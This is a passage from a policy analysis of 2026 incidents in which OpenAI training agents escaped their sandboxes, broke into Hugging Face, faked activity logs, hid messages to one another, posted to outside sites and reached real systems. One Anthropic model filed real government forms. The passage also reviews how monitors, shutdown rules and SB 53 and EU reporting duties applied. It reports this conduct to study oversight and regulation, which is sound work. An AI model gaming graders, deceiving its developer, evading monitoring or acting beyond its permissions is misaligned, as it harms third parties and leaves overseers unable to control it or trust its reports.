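The alignment changes address a fault in how OpenAI had trained the prototype. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software but found a way to copy the original, and the grader rewarded it. Across a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents probed the systems around them more and more often. OpenAI had therefore been rewarding a milder form of the behaviour seen in the Hugging Face incident, which it later wrote "should never have occurred".

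The incident response changes are the least expensive and may be the most important. Better isolation would have made an escape harder, but in June and July OpenAI had alerts that nobody was clearly obliged to act on. Under the new 30-minute rule, responders would need a reason to continue the test, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

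### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September another OpenAI model in training got past its network restrictions. It was doing an ordinary search task and had no permission to use the live internet, but it sent questions to a public chatbot. This did far less harm than the July attack. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the incident was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its new security measures in August.

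Monitoring had improved a lot since July, when OpenAI took more than a week to discover the attack. This time, a top-level alert came about 12 minutes after the model first succeeded in contacting the outside, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026).

OpenAI had a good rule for stopping the run, but the system that should have ended it automatically failed, and staff were unsure for a time whether it had stopped. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert, five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had given its responders.

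The escape also exposed a familiar gap in monitoring. One of OpenAI's systems could have detected this kind of network activity, but it did not cover the training environment involved. Some earlier attempts had also received too low a severity rating. Kahn concludes that the August improvements were insufficient, which is fair for containment and shutdown but too harsh for the monitoring that caught the escape.

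OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September. It covered training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools inside the company, but customers could still use its products. OpenAI said it would not restart the affected run and that further pauses were possible. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training without internet access on 23 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments and a large campaign in which its strongest models attacked the new barriers. The models found further ways to escape and to communicate between isolated tasks. Discovering such weaknesses in a deliberate attack is much better than discovering them in a training run, but it also suggests that there may be more.

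The pauses are relevant to Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work for two weeks and then for about four, yet it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by December. A company can evidently pause briefly and remain among the leaders. This is weak evidence about longer pauses, and OpenAI did not pause entirely alone, since Anthropic also suspended non-essential training after its own incidents.

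### What METR and Redwood Research agreed not to ask

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood Research on an independent investigation. Published accounts disagree about the period it covered. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and a short post about the findings (Greenblatt, 2026) both give 7 to 13 July. The full report states that OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but that almost all the data came from 7 July or later.

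Only the longer of the two date ranges covers the advice of 27 June and the response to the July outage, but the investigators had almost no data from those days and had agreed not to assess how OpenAI responded. Neither range includes the warning signs in May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did and why, whether they concealed it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. It was a good question, although the answer somewhat favours OpenAI because it makes the behaviour look like the product of an unusual test.

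Several other questions were out of scope:

- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well the safeguards had worked, and how far the break-in had gone
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate

Within these limits, OpenAI was generous. It had planned to host the investigators for two days but allowed six after they found gaps in the data. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. METR and Redwood took no payment. To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to its sender. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents that sent well over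 95% of the relevant messages.

The investigators still depended on OpenAI. They could not run the prototype or collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the scope and terms, and it did remove some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. The investigators said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they had noted. They also had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They acknowledged that they could not rule out deception in its analysis.

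The question about a wider pattern became more important nine days after the report appeared, when researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By late September, Kahn reports, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and some in which agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

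The narrow inquiry was still worth doing. Without it, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked another company, and few outsiders ever see a model's raw reasoning. Three people with six days could not have answered all twelve questions as well as they answered seven. The more serious problem is that nobody independent of OpenAI was responsible for answering the other five. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI had hired it, and the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees such matters, is part of OpenAI's board.

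Voluntary access also lets the company under investigation choose the questions and refuse access next time. State attorneys general can investigate without the company's permission. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena the week the reports came out, and others asked the company to preserve its documents. Those inquiries began after the harm, and whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the incident is a separate question.

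## California's frontier AI law: a reporting duty that a major incident did not trigger

California was the first US state to make frontier AI developers report serious incidents. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

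### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to do that much work. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

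| Duty | Who has it | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | The public |
| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
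| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Let risk staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers; large ones must also offer an anonymous internal channel | The attorney general, federal authorities or managers |

A developer must issue a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. OpenAI never released the prototype that accounted for most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so it did not have to issue one for that model. The duty to summarize risks from internal use was more relevant. The summary is normally due every three months, but a large developer can choose another reasonable schedule, and the duty covers only assessments the company has made. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that such a duty rewards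 companies for assessing less unless the law also sets minimum requirements for the assessment.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). It may exclude a researcher who builds training runs and notices agents reaching the internet. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53, but it offers little help if what they saw broke no rule.

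Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for each one. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no fine under the penalty clause if they fail to, because it applies only to large developers.

Many of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

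- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Stolen data can count as property damage because the definition of property includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

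### The company writes the rules and the state enforces them

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as first steps, and SB 53 put these into law. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) described its approach as "trust but verify". The state lets companies design their own safeguards, since they have most of the expertise, and then verifies their claims.

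Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and internal use. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the final bill, the law sets no particular standards for that approach. A framework with a very high capability threshold can therefore satisfy the law as well as one with a low threshold. But METR points out that a company's commitments in its framework are legally binding once the framework is published.

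This gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company writes that it will suspend internal use of a model whenever its monitoring has been down for an hour, while another writes that it will "take appropriate steps" to maintain monitoring. Monitoring then fails for a day at both companies, and both keep using their models. The first company has broken its framework and risks a fine, but the second probably hasn't, even though its staff did the same thing.

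OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified its safeguards is precise enough to create this problem. If the Preparedness Framework is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the attorney general could ask a court whether OpenAI broke that promise by continuing some of the work on Astra in August 2026. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic gave a different reason, and there is no evidence that the law caused the change, but a company worried about liability would have done the same.

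SB 53 has two protections against a large developer weakening the commitments in its framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the state does not have to agree with the justification. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, which limits how far its practice can depart from what it has published.

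The size of the penalty matters too. If suspending a model for a month would cost $100 million, a company that cared only about money would rather pay a $1 million fine. But a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over internal documents, which may deter it more than the fine does.

The main defence of the design is that legislators do not know enough to prescribe safeguards. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (November 2026), calls this an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. Brookings makes a similar case for starting with structured transparency, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* regards the law's limited scope as its strength.

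Google's training error shows how a sensible-looking rule could backfire. A legislator in 2025 might well have wanted developers to penalise any sign of cheating in a model's written reasoning. Google's figures suggest that this would have taught models to cheat without writing about it. SB 53 left such choices to engineers, so it did not make this kind of mistake a legal requirement.

However, this argument applies mainly to technical methods. A legislator can require that someone on call have the authority to shut down a test environment without knowing how to isolate one. It also doesn't take much technical knowledge to require an outside audit or a framework that states how often a filter may fail. The think tank ARI (2026) proposes that every developer's framework meet minimum federal standards of adequacy, with independent checks of compliance. Companies could still choose their methods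 under such a rule, but they could no longer comply with the law by making empty promises.

SB 53 also relies much more on trust than on verification. A company's framework must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the statute with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at a legislative hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

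### The Hugging Face incident under each part of the definition

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion by 20 July 2026, so a report under the 15-day deadline would have been due around 4 August. An event counts as a critical safety incident if it fits any of the four kinds listed in the statute.

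| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, resulting in death or bodily injury | The agents took credentials, data and code, and nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | The agents escaped their test environment, but nobody was hurt | No |
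| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, under further conditions | The agents evaded OpenAI's controls during a hacking test | Disputed |

The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Both acts appear in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and the incident fell short of that definition only in the scale of its harm. Late amendments by the legislature were part of the reason the reporting duty did not apply. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) records that they had limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

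Because SB 53's reporting duty requires harm, it usually doesn't cover a model that escapes without hurting anyone. A report could do the most good in that case, since it would give the state a chance to act before the next escape. If a model kills someone, the state will probably hear about it even without a required report.

The deception category requires that the model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, that it do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and that the manner demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". It does not require harm. Arnold and Llerena considered each condition in July and found all three uncertain.

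They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because little information was public at the time. An agent can use a software flaw to break through a barrier without deceiving anyone. By September there was better evidence. Pho reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a clear way to deceive whoever relies on it, so the incident probably met this condition.

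### Whether a hacking test is "designed to elicit this behavior"

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July. The article said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to find out whether agents would falsify its logs.

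The statute requires the deception to be "against the frontier developer", and the test asked the agents to attack the software in their assigned tasks, not OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that hacking and deception are hard to separate, because hackers use stolen credentials, disguise their traffic and cover their tracks. On this argument, a test that rewards hacking and has its filters off also elicits deception, and an agent that uses these techniques on the wrong target has only mistaken the target. The argument has some force as a description of hacking, but it does not show that the test elicited deception against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena also thought that the test had not been designed to elicit this behaviour.

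The likely purpose of the exclusion supports the narrow reading. Developers sometimes give a model an opportunity to deceive them to see whether it will. OpenAI did something similar after the incident when it gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra a chance to attack the security systems around their exercises. If OpenAI had to report each of Sol's attacks to the state, it would have a reason to stop running a useful experiment.

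Unexpected deception is different because the developer has learned that its model is more dangerous than its staff thought. If every evaluation qualified for the exclusion, the reporting duty would also be weakest where developers switch off safeguards and run their most capable unreleased models. A regulator could settle most cases by checking whether the developer had named the behaviour in the test plan.

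### The state's conclusion

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Pho. The strongest basis for this conclusion is the requirement that the way the deception was carried out demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities also increases the harm it could do, so greater ability alone cannot satisfy the condition.

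The condition is also vague. Suppose an expert put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from OpenAI's models at 0.1% before the incident and 0.3% after learning about it. The estimate tripled, which sounds material, but rose by only 0.2 percentage points, which a company could call immaterial. The attack only revealed how dangerous the models already were, but the word "demonstrates" suggests that this is enough.

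The practical difficulty is that a developer must estimate catastrophic risk before it knows whether it has to send the state a report, and that report would help the state make its own estimate.

 Arnold and Llerena make the same objection, and argue that reporting should produce this information instead of depending on it.

The state's conclusion was defensible when Snow gave it, 16 days before OpenAI's technical report, but the evidence for a duty to report became stronger afterwards. The Office of Emergency Services did not change its position. A spokesperson told Pho that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but this incident was unusual because hundreds of AI agents attacked another company on their own initiative.

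The legislature had set the level of harm that triggers a report. OpenAI set the limits for its own test, measured the risk, and was the first to judge whether the incident qualified. The Office of Emergency Services could review any report it received, including one from a member of the public. Nobody in the state government could use SB 53 to stop the test.

Even if a report had been mandatory, the state would have learned very little from it. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. It would have been exempt from public records requests, and the public would have seen only anonymised, aggregated information in an annual report that begins in 2027. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures were far more detailed, although OpenAI chose what they covered.

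Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation of the incident. He may not need to show that OpenAI should have reported it, because SB 53 also lets him sue a large developer for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about it. The investigation could therefore show how enforceable a published framework is in court.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the incident

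State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* supports his view. Its definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and it required neither deception nor injury. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and OpenAI's network isolation failed.

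But SB 1047 also required that the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". A similar condition causes most of the difficulty in SB 53, although SB 1047 did not require the increase to be material. Wiener is probably right about the incident, but OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether it met this condition.

A report on the attack itself might not have changed much. SB 53 left out SB 1047's 72-hour reporting deadline, according to the law firm ZwillGen. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a day after it told Hugging Face, so the public learned of the attack about as quickly as the state would have. A report in May could have been more valuable, because one OpenAI team had already seen agents reach the internet without permission. A duty to report autonomous behaviour might have made the company examine that event seven weeks before the attack peaked.

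SB 1047 also required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Either could have helped, given how slowly OpenAI stopped its agents in July. But an annual audit could have missed a fault that appeared between audits, and a developer that can shut a model down might not do so.

In his veto message, quoted by KQED, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and "could give the public a false sense of security". SB 53 is open to the same objection because it also applies only above a high computing threshold. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Pho they did not regret doing so. Khanna prefers federal regulation, which would avoid different rules in each state, but no such regulation existed in July 2026.

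### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, according to Arnold and Llerena. If the Hugging Face incident fell below California's threshold, it should fall below the other two as well. Identical definitions simplify compliance for companies, but they also leave the same gap in all three states.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, gives New York's reporting deadline as 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. A shorter deadline helps the state respond while an attack is still in progress, but only if the company has to report the incident. Illinois also requires outside audits, which could uncover problems that a company has no duty to report.

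Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what agencies can do with information about internal use. In Illinois, they write, a report could end up "locked away in a state agency". National security agencies may be better able to judge a report about an unreleased model that hacks, but the state must be able to share it with them.

### OpenAI's request and the attempts to widen the law

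On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

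OpenAI's definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and would not require anyone to be hurt. It would leave out several other events a regulator might want to know about.

| Event in 2026 | Reportable under SB 53? | Covered by OpenAI's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in training reach the internet without permission (May) | Probably not | Probably not, unless they threatened someone's confidential data |
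| Agents take over an internal OpenAI service (July) | Possibly, if they deceived OpenAI | No, because the target was OpenAI itself |
| Agents break into Hugging Face (July) | No, according to the state | Yes |
| A model in training questions a public chatbot (September) | Probably not | Probably not |

The two events before the Hugging Face attack were the warnings OpenAI failed to act on. A definition that requires a threat to an outside organisation would have excluded at least one of them. OpenAI's proposal is still an improvement, and it was unusual for a company to ask for a duty that would have applied to its own recent conduct.

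Anthropic disclosed another hard case in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. The harm was trivial, but the model had acted on a real government system without permission for months, and similar behaviour with a different form might do serious damage.

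A definition wide enough to cover every unexpected action by every agent would overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services with reports and make the serious cases harder to find. Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting urgent reports to the most severe incidents and collecting many of the others periodically, with some of the information anonymised and aggregated. They also want an agency to be able to adjust the rules as it learns which events matter. This seems better than trying to write a perfect definition in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the "critical" incidents it covers.

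SB 53 has no such mechanism for its definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to make any change. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Newsom asked officials to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, including those that developers had recently reported. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, such as the "kill switch". The officials' recommendations of 18 November include wider incident reporting and baseline standards set by the state instead of by companies, the governor's office announced in *Governor Newsom's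 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). With state standards, companies would no longer be bound only by the rules they chose to write for themselves.

These are still recommendations, but Newsom signed two related bills in September. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as a state-recognised framework for AI auditing. SB 813 provides for independent organisations that assess AI systems for risk, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. The bills could supply the verification that SB 53 lacks, but neither changes which incidents a developer must report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that at the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after such incidents.

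Carnegie's report treats SB 53 as a first step. Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also recommend that the state decide how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so the report draws on knowledge of both government and industry but is not fully independent of either.

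The recommendation on incidents is the most urgent, because the argument for starting with transparency depends on it. That argument is that SB 53's weak rules are acceptable now because they will produce evidence to justify better ones later. In the law's first year, much of the best evidence came from companies' voluntary disclosures, outside researchers and the victims of attacks. OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

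## The European Union's code of practice: risk management as a legal duty

OpenAI sent its notice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in the EU, including foreign companies, to manage the risks of those models. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 breaks this duty down into steps. California's law largely holds a company to its own framework, whereas the EU code specifies much of what the framework must contain. But the code still leaves the company to propose how much risk is acceptable.

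### Which models the AI Act covers and what they require

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act ties this risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, because the model is widely used or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

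Checking each new model against this definition would take a long time, so the Act uses computing power as a shortcut. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. The 10,000 chips in the California example would reach it in about 12 days instead of 116. The Commission can adjust the criteria as technology develops, and a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even if it meets the criteria.

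Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, gives developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

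These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The code's steps from framework to incident report

Article 55 does not define what counts as an adequate assessment or safeguard. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in the details with ten commitments on safety and security. The process follows the usual risk management cycle and adds reports to the AI Office.

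A company starts with a safety framework that describes its risk levels, the safeguards each level calls for, and when it expects its models to reach a higher level. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must also review the framework at least once a year, and the review must cover any failures to follow it.

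The company then identifies the model's risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. This stops companies from leaving out inconvenient risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for manipulation, and Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the core risks in its August Risk Report, but both companies signed the code, so they must assess both risks for the EU.

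For each risk, the company tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a real attacker would, and guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. The estimate can be in words instead of numbers, which is a weakness because a company might describe both 0.1% and 10% as "unlikely", even though those starting probabilities led to opposite decisions in the invented safeguard example.

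Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if they are. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

The code treats safety and security measures separately. Safety measures, such as filters, must withstand attempts to get around them. For security, the company must specify which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, as well as insiders. The code counts AI models as possible insiders, so companies need isolated environments that reduce the risk of a model copying itself out. A company need not secure a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, which is sensible because a thief would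 gain little.

By the day of release, the company must normally give the AI Office a report on the model. In it, the company justifies its decision to proceed and describes what would invalidate that justification. The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that it cannot pick only flattering examples. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, there is still a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of five samples will show it, but the AI Office can ask for more.

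The report must also cover changes that affect how well safeguards work, and the code's example is a model's written reasoning becoming harder to read. This requirement goes further than the Act's general duty to document training methods. Google has signed the code, so the AI Office should learn from Google's report that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models. But the report covers models that a company puts on the market, so it might never mention a small experimental run like the one in which Google accidentally penalised the reasoning.

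After a serious incident, the company must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

### Who is responsible inside the company

The code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and describes an arrangement it will accept for each.

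| Responsibility | What it involves | Accepted arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, including by assessing risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
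| Assurance | Telling the board whether the risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

Ownership, monitoring and assurance correspond to the three lines model, and oversight is the board's role above them. Under the code, a company that adopts all four arrangements is presumed to have met this commitment. It can organise itself differently if responsibilities are still clear, so an internal auditor is not strictly compulsory. Even so, the code sets a much higher standard than most companies had set for themselves, especially on internal audit.

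The most useful rule separates ownership of risk from monitoring. An executive whose product is due for release has an interest in a low risk estimate, so somebody else should make the estimate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer fits the monitoring role awkwardly, because the officer also approves releases with the chief executive and then has a stake in the view that they were safe.

The code requires a separate monitor but does not give it a veto. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could therefore fill that role, even though the chief executive can overrule the group.

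Companies must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. They need computing power because monitoring can use a lot of it, as OpenAI found with its internal monitor. The code suggests anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

Assigning responsibilities to executives is easier than making responsibilities clear to the rest of the staff. OpenAI is a signatory, yet in June and July 2026 its staff received alerts that nobody was clearly obliged to act on. An engineer on call at night cannot learn from a table of responsibilities whether they may stop a test. The AI Office could reasonably ask a company who has that authority, since the code requires clear responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation".

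### When outsiders have to test a model

A company must have independent outsiders evaluate its model as well as testing it internally. The testers need relevant expertise, secure systems and no financial dependence on the company. They should get access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its written reasoning. There are two exceptions:

- *The model is similar to one already assessed.* It must be about as safe as the earlier model or safer.
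- *The company cannot find qualified testers.* It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The exception for failed searches is reasonable while there are few qualified testers, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that good testers would refuse. The company has to justify using the exception in its report to the AI Office, which should deter the most obvious abuses.

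The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would let outside organisations test GPT-6 Astra, and it released the model on 3 September. Testers who started on the day of the announcement would have had at most 19 business days before the release.

After release, the company must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable models, again with an exception for similar models. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. METR and Redwood Research had less protection when they investigated the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. However, the code protects evaluators who test released models, not those who investigate accidents.

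### Who signed, who refused and what standards will change

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's copyright and transparency duties.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Kaplan has a point that the code is more detailed, since Article 55 does not mention a chief risk officer or five random test samples. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that rejects the code must still comply with Article 55, with less guidance on how to do so. Other developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also missing from the Commission's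 list of signatories, but that does not prove they refused to sign.

The Commission promises companies that sign the code less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance another way. But following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are technical specifications that will eventually offer companies stronger legal protection than the code. Under *Article 55*, a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers, so the Commission would have to show why the company had nevertheless fallen short. The standards for these models are unfinished, so for now companies can use the code to show that they comply. Companies that have not signed the code, including Meta, must show that they have adequate alternatives.

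Good standards could make the code's vaguer terms easier to enforce. For example, the code often requires "state-of-the-art" methods, and a standard could specify how many attempts a tester should make to get past a filter. Acceptable risk would be harder to standardise, because it is mostly a judgement about what society should tolerate. Standards also take time to write, so a fixed test may be out of date by the time companies have to use it.

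### The AI Office since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They include demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering companies to reduce risks, and imposing fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far above California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

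According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The Office also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) links to a report that more than 30 providers received the requests.

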